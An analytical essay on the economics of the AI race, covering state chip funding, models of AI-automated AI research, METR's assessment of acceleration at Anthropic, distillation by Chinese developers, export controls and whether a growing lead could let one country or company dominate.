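China's government has supported its chip industry through a national investment fund, which raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion (about $48 billion) in 2024. The first two rounds came before the American restrictions on AI chips began in October 2022. The second round was 47% larger than the first, and the third was 69% larger than the second. The restrictions may have made the third round larger, but the fund was already growing quickly.

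The European Union is putting public money into AI partly in the hope of catching up. In February 2025 Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, rejected the idea that Europe was too late for the AI race and announced a plan to raise €200 billion. Companies and investors had already pledged €150 billion, and the European Union was to add €50 billion.

Zhang and colleagues cite plans by the four largest American cloud companies to invest about $325 billion in 2025, and forecasts of more than $500 billion for 2026. China's third chip fund, which has to last for years, was worth less than two months of that 2025 investment. Governments aren't paying for most of the industry's growth, but they can help in ways that cost them little, such as approving power stations quickly or protecting local companies from imports, so they have more influence than their spending alone would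 indicate.

Income also isn't a reliable guide to how far behind a country's AI is. China's six leading AI firms earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, yet their models have usually been only months behind. State support and cheaper ways to follow a leader, such as training on its models' outputs, explain some of this.

### Rivalry and expected profit

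No good estimate exists of how much AI investment would disappear if the United States and China stopped competing, but investors' behaviour suggests that most private money depends on expected profit. After news in December 2026 that OpenAI's revenue had stopped growing, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, fell by 12% in a day. Nvidia's fell by 8%, though its chief executive's difficult Senate hearing the day before may have contributed. Investors who expected governments to fund the race regardless of sales should have reacted less to the news.

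Rivalry between companies is harder to separate from profit, because much of the profit comes from beating rivals. Zhang and colleagues estimate that 76 to 86% of spending on new model versions only replaces value that existing versions are losing, mostly to competitors. By their formula, a main paid developer that stopped improving its models alone would lose 87% of its share in a year. If all the main paid developers stopped at once, each would lose 41%, to free and open models. On a logarithmic scale, that is a quarter of the rate, so about three quarters of the pressure on each company comes from the other main paid developers.

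## AI systems that speed up AI research

An AI developer usually needs customers or investors to pay for its next round of research. But it can also use its AI in that research and benefit without selling anything. This is automated AI research, the shortest form of the reinvestment loop. Better AI makes the research more productive, which in turn leads to better AI.

People in the industry often call the use of AI to speed up AI research "recursive self-improvement". METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models, notes that some apply the term to any feedback from AI to AI research, while others reserve it for AI that improves itself without human help. Progress speeds up only if the feedback is strong enough, and the feedback could be too weak even if AI did all the research.

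### An equation for software progress

Let $A$ be the efficiency of a developer's software. If $A$ doubles, the developer can train an equally good model with half the computing power. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate that better software cut the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a 2019 system, by a factor of 700 in seven years. A simplified version of their model is

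$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=g\,R\,A^{-\beta}$$

The left side is the growth rate of software efficiency, $A$. $R$ is research effort, and $g$ is the growth rate at the start, when $A$ and $R$ are both 1. The number $\beta$ measures how quickly good ideas get harder to find. If $\beta$ is 1, a developer that has doubled its efficiency needs twice the research effort to keep growing at the same rate.

When people do the research, $R$ grows only as fast as the developer can hire. When AI does it, better software also adds research effort. Suppose that $R=A^m$, so that $m$ measures how much effort better software adds. The growth rate becomes

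$$\frac{\dot A}{A}=g\,A^{m-\beta}$$

If $m$ is larger than $\beta$, growth gets faster as the software improves, even if the developer hires nobody and buys no chips. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. If $m$ is smaller than $\beta$, growth slows down.

In the table, $m$ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

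| $\beta$ | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 4.9 months | 0.9 months | 28 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 6 months | 5 years |
| 1.3 | 7.4 months | 39 months | 15 years |

In the bottom row, AI does all the research and progress still slows down. Machines that design better machines would cause an intelligence explosion only if ideas don't get harder to find too quickly, though the mathematician I.J. Good wrote in 1965 that with such machines "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". In the top row, the formula breaks down after 32 months, when efficiency becomes infinite.

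In a 2025 report for Forethought, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson studied how past progress in software and AI depended on research effort. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's estimates imply that software progress doesn't accelerate by itself. This means $\beta$ is above zero in the equation, so an acceleration would need AI to add research effort. How much effort AI adds is the least certain part of the problem.

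### When experiments need more computing power

Researchers have to test their ideas, and a test may require training a model on thousands of chips. A developer with unlimited AI systems doing research could still have a long queue for those chips. The AI systems also need chips to run, which makes the queue longer.

One common way to model this, from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, is

$$R=L^{0.55}E^{0.45}$$

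where $L$ is research labour, human or AI, and $E$ is the computing power available for experiments. With $E$ fixed, ten times as much labour raises research effort 3.5 times. This is enough to move the top row of the previous table to the other side of the threshold. If better software adds only labour, $m$ falls from 1 to 0.55, which is less than 0.7, and ten doublings take more than eight years instead of 28 months.

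Labour and compute may be even harder to substitute. Suppose instead that

$$R=\frac{2}{1/L+1/E}$$

Ten times as much labour then raises research effort only 1.8 times, and no amount of labour can more than double it. Cunningham and colleagues report that Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried in 2025 to use changes in the inputs' relative prices to estimate how easily AI developers can replace one input with the other, but got inconclusive results. So nobody knows which formula is closer to the truth. The answer probably also depends on the researchers, since a good one may be able to test an idea with a much smaller experiment.

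AI may also be good at improving only some parts of the software. If training involves two processes that each use half of the compute, making one of them infinitely efficient only halves the total compute needed. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI can help with the other part.

### From more code to faster progress

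Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code.

Anthropic says that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the code is also for jobs that people wouldn't otherwise have done. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes to reduce one type of error. The engineer in charge thought this would have taken a person four years, but if nobody would have spent four years on it, the company didn't save four years of useful work. In its own surveys, METR similarly distinguishes how much faster people finish tasks from the value of what they produce.

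In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much more they produced with its Mythos Preview model than they would have without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that, if this were literally true, Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI and have every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. The essay calls this very unlikely, and Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

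In May 2026, METR criticised an earlier survey that Anthropic had used as evidence that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. It agreed that the risk was very low, but mostly because of other evidence. It also objected that Anthropic's argument ignored the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of the work itself.

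Controlled trials would measure AI's effect better than surveys, but they have become hard to run. Developers in a METR trial admitted withholding tasks they didn't want to risk having to do without AI. One compared working without it to crossing a city on foot after getting used to Uber. If people leave out the tasks where AI helps most, the trial will underestimate AI's effect.

Even a true fourfold gain for researchers would speed up AI progress by much less. Researchers also need compute for experiments, and a model's ability depends on the compute used to train it as well as on the software. Suppose that software efficiency normally triples each year and training compute grows 4.5-fold, roughly in line with the estimates Cunningham and colleagues cite. With Greenblatt's formula and no extra compute, more labour would at first have these effects:

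| Research labour | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times | 2.1 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times | 3.3 times | 2.0 times |

Anthropic also gives Claude tests with a definite score, including one in which it must make a small training program run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast.

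An AI's ability to choose what to work on is harder to test. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had gone down an unhelpful path and asked Claude models what they would do next. In 64% of these cases, a second copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice. In 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

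### METR's assessment of Anthropic

From August to October 2026, METR staff spent eleven weeks studying whether research at Anthropic had sped up. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, including test scores for unreleased models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that research had sped up, and that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, meaning tasks whose results a program or an AI model can grade.

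The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models, perhaps because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was.

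METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current speedup, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. METR also found no bottleneck holding progress back. But AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

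Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company's public statements had been more cautious than its private ones. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version of the same document.

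Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was not part of the assessment, estimates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress would at first require research labour to be four to nine times as productive. Because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, the figure might now need to be about ten. Anthropic staff informally report a figure of about twelve. The agreement is encouraging, but informal reports have the same problems as surveys.

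*R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI accounts for less than half of that acceleration. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but a company whose researchers become more productive also has good reason to buy more compute for experiments. If labour and experimental compute grew together, labour would account for 55% of their combined effect under Greenblatt's formula, and 55% of METR's 80% is 44%.

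Some of this disagreement is about how to divide the credit between AI and compute, since Anthropic would have had less use for the extra compute without AI to run more experiments. The division matters for the loop because a better model can supply more research labour by itself, whereas a developer has to buy chips with money from customers and investors.

### How far the loop is from sustaining itself

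Anthropic could be progressing twice as fast and still be below the threshold. AI might speed up research once, then research might gradually slow again as new ideas become harder to find.

Cunningham and colleagues made a rough estimate of the loop's strength in September 2026. They assumed that software efficiency and research effort were both tripling each year. If tripling effort each year keeps efficiency tripling each year, $\beta$ is 1, so each doubling of efficiency has to double research effort. Doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many tests, so each point has to raise research effort by about 15%.

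To see whether it does, they took the fourfold gain in Anthropic's survey and spread it over the 16 points that separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, from Claude Opus 4.8:

$$4^{1/16}\approx1.09$$

That is 9% a point. In the earlier equation, $m$ is 0.56, a little over half of what the loop needs.

This number is very uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that software efficiency grows tenfold a year, rather than threefold. With the same growth in effort, that would lower $\beta$ to 0.48, and the loop would already be above the threshold. But the fourfold gain applies only to labour. If labour is 55% of research effort, $m$ is 0.31, which is below the threshold on either estimate.

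The average also hides any recent change in the return. If the first 8 of those 16 points had raised productivity by only 10% in total, the other 8 would have had to raise it by more than 15% each to produce the fourfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the return is rising, and do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

### Naam's doubts and Patel's reasons for expecting an explosion

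In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam cites Cunningham and colleagues' model but finds a much larger shortfall than they did. If their other numbers are right, Naam's estimate corresponds to a productivity gain of about 1.3 to 1.6 times over the same 16 points, instead of 4 times. That isn't unreasonable, because technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. Much of the disagreement may therefore depend on how much one trusts what Anthropic's staff reported.

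Naam also argues that real research is harder than benchmarks, that steady progress has needed exponentially growing resources, and that better AI may be necessary just to keep up the present pace. In the equation, if human effort stops growing, AI has to contribute something just to keep progress from slowing down, so evidence that AI does a lot of research isn't evidence of an explosion.

Another of Naam's arguments was that there were no signs of acceleration, which looks weaker since METR's assessment came out in November. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone looking only at public models could reasonably have seen one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise the usual rate of progress. The scores of internal models make that view hard to maintain. Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Naam had acknowledged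 that forecasters keep underestimating AI.

Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Patel, a podcast host, had thought until recently that superintelligence was most of a decade away, but changed that view largely because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours.

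The philosopher Toby Ord objects that AI has mostly automated proof and shows very little sign of being able to ask powerful questions or find new fields. Patel replies that AI research needs these abilities less than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand things, so a proof without new ideas may disappoint them, but AI developers are happy with any change that makes training cheaper or models better, whether or not anybody understands why it works. Much of AI research consists of trying many ideas and connecting results from different areas, which AI already does very well. Patel's example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which appeared in 2017. A researcher friend of Patel's thinks people could have invented it two years earlier from existing ideas.

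Anthropic argues that great insights are rare in AI and that most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it.

Results in AI research can be harder to check than mathematical proofs. A computer can check a proof with little computation, but the only way to be sure that a new training method works at full size may be to train a full-size model. In an Anthropic experiment, AI agents worked on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. The agents used only about $18,000 of compute, but their result didn't transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

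Patel's argument is a good reason to expect AI to produce and test small-scale ideas extremely fast. It is a weaker reason to expect progress in the largest models to speed up as much, unless small experiments turn out to reliably predict the results of large ones. METR did not find a bottleneck, which somewhat supports Patel's argument, but a shortage of compute might appear only once AI labour is much more plentiful.

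The economics writer Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, is agnostic and doubts that the answer matters much in practice, because he expects AI to be far better than people at most things soon anyway. The answer matters more for a race, because accelerating growth can make a small head start very valuable.

### What automation does to a lead

Suppose a leader is six months ahead of its rival and both make one year of progress each year. The leader then builds a system that doubles the leader's rate of progress.

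If the leader keeps this system to itself and the rival learns nothing from it, the rival reaches the same level six months later and doubles its own speed too. By then the leader has made further progress that would have taken a year at the old rate. The gap in capability has doubled, from half a year of progress at the old rate to a full year, but the rival is still six months behind in time.

If the leader sells the system immediately, the rival can use it for its own research, and both speed up. The gap in capability stays the same, but the rival's delay falls to three months because it now advances twice as fast.

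Above the threshold, the gap in capability can grow much larger even if the delay stays the same. In the case where ten doublings took 28 months, a rival that stays exactly six months behind is half as efficient as the leader after the leader's first doubling, and only about one twenty-first as efficient after the tenth. This is one way technology could contribute to its own growth in Sytsma's model, provided copying doesn't close the gap faster.

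In practice, the main rivals are automating at about the same time, so neither OpenAI nor Anthropic seems to have had the benefits to itself for long. According to a chart reproduced by Willison (2026), the median OpenAI researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August. Patel reports that Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's AI research work in February and more than 26% in August.

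AI developers use some systems themselves before selling them. Willison's best guess is that OpenAI's spending jumped in late July because staff got access to the model it later released as GPT-6 Astra. Developers also try to protect what they learn. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to tell how large a lead is, or whether a developer that promises to slow down has done so.

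But a developer that keeps its best model to itself gives up sales that would help pay for experiments. Cunningham and colleagues extend their model to include this income, and in that version the research loop and the income loops can together produce a self-sustaining acceleration even if neither would be enough alone. With the research loop at 0.56, the income loops would have to supply the other 0.44. They would also work more slowly, since a company has to earn the money and then wait for new data centres.

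## Whether a growing lead becomes decisive or is copied away

Faster AI research would give a developer better models, but a country needs factories, power stations and weapons to dominate other countries. In a Forethought essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, Tom Davidson argues that the acceleration could spread to the whole economy. A country can't currently turn extra output into extra workers quickly, but with AGI and capable robots it could, and those workers would produce more output to pay for still more workers. Davidson expects this to make growth superexponential, though he acknowledges that most economists don't expect AGI to speed up growth much.

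Suppose that one country has an output of 2, another has an output of 1, and both follow the equation for superexponential growth from earlier, with $k=0.01$:

$$Y(t)=\frac{Y_0}{1-kY_0t}$$

| Year | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Ratio | Larger country's yearly growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% |
| 25 | 4 | 1.33 | 3 | 4% |
| 40 | 10 | 1.67 | 6 | 10% |
| 49 | 100 | 1.96 | 51 | 100% |

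For the first 25 years, the larger country just looks like a successful economy. Most of the divergence happens in the last nine years. A country would eventually have to double its output every couple of years to end up with nearly all of the world's output. Davidson thinks very advanced technology might allow output to double in weeks.

The smaller country stays 50 years behind the larger one, reaching an output of 2 in year 50 and 4 in year 75. The ratio of their outputs grows because 50 years of growth later multiplies output by much more.

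### Trade, suppliers and the fear of being next

The two countries in the example don't trade. Countries that trade a lot tend to grow together, so Davidson applies the equation to trading blocs instead. The United States produces about 25% of world output. If all the other countries formed a single bloc, it would outgrow the United States. With starting sizes of 1 and 3 and the same $k$, the American share would fall below 5% within 30 years.

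A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest of the world. Davidson thinks AI could take the United States past that point, because Britain's share of world output grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the US share would rise from 25% to about 73%.

Eightfold seems generous, though. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Britain's share grew about eightfold between 1500 and 1870, but only about threefold between 1700 and 1870. A threefold rise would leave the United States with exactly half, which is the threshold. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so an alliance seems a more realistic candidate than a single country.

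No country makes everything it needs, either. The Dutch company ASML, for example, is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output by two thirds. Each country's share of world output would stay the same, so a country with more than half would still have more than half. It could also threaten to stop trading to negotiate better terms, or withdraw from trade gradually to avoid the sudden loss.

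But the losses might not be equal. A country that cut itself off from ASML and Taiwan's chip factories could lose more than countries that still had access to them. And even equal losses would slow the divergence a great deal. In the example, if both countries' outputs fell by two thirds at the start, the ratio would take 147 years, instead of 49, to reach 51. Davidson expects the loss to be brief because a fast-growing economy could soon replace its missing suppliers. That is plausible if growth is already extremely fast, but much less so in the early years.

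A country might also refuse to join such a bloc for fear that other members would later form a smaller bloc and outgrow it too. Davidson imagines 100 people who each control an equal share of the economy. If 51 of them form a bloc and outgrow the other 49, then 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. A shared ideology might hold the bloc together, or its members might accept the risk. A single country faces less of this risk because its government can stop a region from breaking away.

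### What a leader would have to block

Davidson thinks the most convincing objection is that other countries could copy the leader. Companies in the leading country would compete to sell their AI abroad, and the buyers could learn from it. Even an announcement can help competitors. When OpenAI introduced o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, it published a chart showing that the model did better with more computing power. Davidson thinks this made similar models much easier to build.

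Physical products might spread even faster. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, and advanced AI would be most valuable when combined with them. For example, workers in a German factory might use an American AI system to learn how to build better robots. The American company would earn money from this, but the robots and much of the knowledge would be in Germany.

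Davidson concludes that the leading AI country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The American government would have to forbid sales that make America richer, and many Americans would object to shutting out other democracies. He thinks the most likely version is that the United States and its allies extend their chip export controls to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that seized power might also make the effort. He is less certain about this part of the argument than about any other.

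If the effort succeeded for long enough, the lead could become permanent. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so nearly all of it is still unclaimed. A country with 90% of world output might claim 90% of the solar system's energy and materials, and rivals that later copied all its technology would still have few resources to use it on.

A company could keep its technology to itself more easily than a country could, since it decides what it sells. It would first need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might get by automating research before anyone else and then buying most of the world's AI chips. It would also need more buildings, machines and other physical capital than the rest of the world, which has about $400 trillion's worth.

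Davidson's example generously gives the company $1 trillion of capital and nine months before a competitor catches up. If the capital doubled every month, it would reach

$$\$1\text{ trillion}\times2^9=\$512\text{ trillion}$$

But he estimates that the doubling time soon after AGI is about a year. At that rate the company would have only $1.7 trillion after nine months, and would need almost nine years to reach $400 trillion. In a later note he says that faster doubling is more plausible if an intelligence explosion in software has already happened. He still thinks the company is unlikely to succeed, partly because its government would have strong reasons to step in.

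### Kokotajlo's argument and its mistake

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, argued in 2019 that a company or country could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI progress was gradual, by which he meant something like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times as fast. He thought that a country 30 years ahead of the rest during or after the Industrial Revolution could probably have conquered them. If progress were 10 times as fast, a lead of three years should be enough, and at 100 times as fast, about four months. Technology companies often have leads of this length, and keeping a secret for a year or two is much easier than for 30.

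Kokotajlo later withdrew the argument. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he explains that he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. If a field produces 100 new ideas a year, a leading company with 300 ideas that nobody else knows is three years ahead. If the field speeds up to 1,000 ideas a year, the same 300 ideas put the company less than four months ahead.

The company would need 3,000 secret ideas to stay three years ahead. If it produces only a tenth of the field's new ideas and the rest are public, it can add at most 100 secrets a year. After three years it would have 600, enough for a lead of about seven months. Kokotajlo compares this to two cars with a strong wind behind them. Both go faster, so the car behind needs less time to cover the distance between them.

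If everybody keeps everything secret, the leader stays ahead by the same amount of time, as in Davidson's example. The argument therefore depends on how much of the progress happens inside one organisation. Kokotajlo guesses that a company with 30% of the strategically relevant research at the beginning would probably have enough. He also thinks a company could gain power by taking control of its own government, through lobbying and worse means, without having to fight it.

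Whether a lead lasts also depends on how fast rivals can copy. Suppose engineers in a rival country need six months to take apart a new machine and build their own. If the leader's AI has made progress 100 times as fast, the leader makes what would once have been 50 years of progress in those six months, and the copy is obsolete before it is finished. But if the rival's AI is nearly as good, the rival can probably copy much faster too. A follower that is close behind when the acceleration begins is therefore much harder to outpace than one that is far behind.

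### How closely other AI developers follow

Most of the leading companies keep their models on their own computers and sell access. Open-weight models can be downloaded by anyone, and many of the best ones come from China. Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best models by three months on average, and its estimate for the first months of 2026 was four months.

These averages depend heavily on the tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on nine public tests and eight private ones, whose questions developers can't see. The lag is about twice as long on the private tests. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, found a larger difference when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the results DeepSeek chose to publish, the model was about as good as American models released two months earlier.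 On its own tests, CAISI (2026) found it similar to GPT-5, which was about eight months old.

| Comparison with the best closed or American models | Lag |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, on DeepSeek's own figures | 2 months |
| Open-weight models in early 2026, from Epoch AI | 4 months |
| Open models on public tests | 4 to 6 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, from CAISI | 8 months |
| Open models on private tests | 8 to 10 months |

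DeepSeek's model scored 96% or 97% on three mathematics competitions, within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another language, it scored 44%, while GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can train for a public test, sometimes without meaning to, so the longer lags found on private tests are probably more accurate. CAISI has an interest in showing an American lead, but it chose its tests before seeing the results.

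Security tests of Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed a large gap as well. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated attack on a company's network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. But it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two strongest American models did so in six and seven. A follower can therefore gain a dangerous ability while it is still far less reliable than the leader.

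If the leading developers are speeding up, as METR found at Anthropic, even a steady lag of eight months means a growing gap in capability.

### DeepSeek-R1 and learning from a rival's answers

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that did about as well as o1 on several tests. Gul (2026) says in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* that DeepSeek's rise wiped $1 trillion off American technology stocks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took about $4\times10^{24}$ calculations to train. It guesses that o1 took ten times as many, but calls that figure speculative.

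R1 shows how fast a method can spread once people know it works, but DeepSeek still needed excellent researchers to use it. The army researcher Kyle Dotterrer notes in an essay for the Modern War Institute that nearly all of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied at Chinese universities, and almost half had studied only in China.

A developer can also copy by distillation, which means training its model on a stronger model's answers. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives results for R1 and for smaller models distilled from it. Size here means the number of parameters (adjustable numbers) a model uses at any one time.

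| Model | Size | School mathematics competition (AIME) | Graduate-level science questions (GPQA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled from R1 | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled from R1 | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The larger models distilled from R1 kept most of its ability, but the smallest lost more than half. Developers have distilled R1 with about 4 billion tokens, the short pieces of text that models process. The Chinese company MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Claude.

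Epoch AI weakly concludes that distillation can let a developer match a rival with several times less compute, but probably not ten times less. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu combined. Copying published methods also helps followers, but leaders can copy followers too, especially those that release their models openly.

### The American accusations

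Early in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic accused Chinese developers of large-scale distillation, and the White House made a similar accusation in April. According to PC Gamer, the Chinese embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander". TechRadar reports that the embassy also said China attaches great importance to protecting intellectual property.

In a joint advisory in September, three American security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) said that six companies had taken billions of tokens from American models over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies were DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu). They allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used resellers known as "transfer stations" to hide where they were. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research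 technique, but object to the scale, targeting and evasion.

American developers use the technique on their own models. OpenAI's "mini" models, for example, learned from its larger ones, according to Epoch AI.

The agencies' claim that distillation is the core of these companies' strategy seems too strong, at least for some of them. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which they wouldn't need to do if they could get most of what they wanted from Claude's answers. A developer also generally has to let a reasoning model practise by trial and error, which takes additional compute and engineering.

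Distillation is also limited because a follower can learn only from models it can access. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, argued in April that distilled models may not hold up as American companies get better at detecting the practice, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A leader could also keep its best model to itself if it can do without the income.

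### What export controls have achieved

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese developers have still made good models, but the restrictions may have kept them from catching up. Epoch AI thinks the gap in total compute between American and Chinese developers has probably stayed about the same, although the gap in the compute used to train individual models has grown somewhat. It expects the restrictions, and China's difficulty in making enough chips, to keep the gap in capability from narrowing much over the next two or three years. Zhipu's chief executive has said that the gap may be widening.

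It is hard to tell how much of this the controls caused. Chinese developers earn far less from AI than their American rivals, so they would probably have bought fewer chips even without them. They can also smuggle chips or rent computing power abroad. In December 2025 the American government let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. Dotterrer points out that 18 of the world's 20 largest AI chip clusters mainly used chips of that generation at the time.

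Over a longer period, electricity may help China. The country can generate more than twice as much as the United States and is adding capacity 15 times as fast. This capacity will matter more if China learns to make enough good chips to use it.

Dotterrer also compares AI with nuclear weapons. The physics of the bomb has been in textbooks for decades, but only nine countries have built one, because uranium and the equipment to enrich it are hard to get. Companies mass-produce AI chips for sale, so he thinks governments can't restrict them in the same way. This is mostly right, although the most advanced chips depend on a few suppliers such as ASML, which makes them easier to control than most products.

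These controls fall well short of the effort Davidson describes. They mainly cover hardware, and American companies still publish research and compete to sell AI in most of the world.

### Britain's industrial lead

Britain industrialised first and tried to stop other countries from copying it. It banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted exports of machinery until 1843. In 1789 Samuel Slater, who had trained in an English cotton mill, sailed to the United States despite the ban and built spinning machines there from memory.

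The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated in 1982 how much of the world's manufacturing each country did.

| Year | Britain | United States | Germany | China | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1750 | 1.9% | 0.1% | 2.9% | 32.8% | 24.5% |
| 1830 | 9.5% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 29.8% | 17.6% |
| 1880 | 22.9% | 14.7% | 8.5% | 12.5% | 2.8% |
| 1913 | 13.6% | 32.0% | 14.8% | 3.6% | 1.4% |

By 1913 the United States and Germany had both overtaken Britain in manufacturing. China and India had each manufactured more than Britain in 1830, but by 1913 Britain manufactured almost four times as much as China and almost ten times as much as India. All four countries could in principle have copied British machines. The United States and Germany had the capital and skilled workers to do so, and governments that wanted industry. India was under British rule, and China had suffered decades of war and rebellion.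 The United States also had more land and eventually more people than Britain, so copying was only part of how it got ahead.

The same technology can therefore spread quickly to some countries and hardly at all to others. Britain's share of world manufacturing grew for more than a century, and then countries that were already fairly similar to it caught up. If AI follows the same pattern, the United States and China may stay close to each other while both pull away from countries with less capital and fewer engineers.

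The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (January 2026) asks whether AI will cause a second divergence like the first, the period when industrial countries left the others behind. It calls AI's future effects uncertain, but it also presents American policy as a way to win the race, including through "technology exports". Selling AI to the world may earn a lot of money and make other countries dependent on American suppliers. But Davidson thinks a country must do nearly the opposite to outgrow everyone else.

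The original divergence also separated a group of countries from the rest, so it offers more support for the idea that AI could make the world much less equal than for the idea that one country could end up with nearly everything.

### From wealth to dominance

In 1830 China did about three times as much manufacturing as Britain. Nine years later the two countries went to war, and Britain won easily. Most of China's output came from households and workshops, and its guns and warships were out of date. A large economy lets a country dominate others only if the country can turn its output into better weapons.

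How much better they need to be depends on what counts as dominance. In an online discussion of Kokotajlo's argument, the AI governance researcher Sammy Martin distinguishes between winning a hard war and being able to dictate terms because resistance is hopeless. If the United States of 1965 had appeared just after the Second World War, it could have dictated terms, because nobody could have stopped its hundreds of missiles. The real United States of 1949 had a nuclear monopoly but couldn't count on a quick Soviet surrender.

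A leader today would face rivals that already have nuclear weapons, and these don't require a large economy. North Korea has them despite being one of the world's poorer countries. Suppose that a rival has 200 warheads and the leader can destroy or intercept each one with a probability of 99%. The chance that at least one gets through is

$$1-0.99^{200}\approx87\%$$

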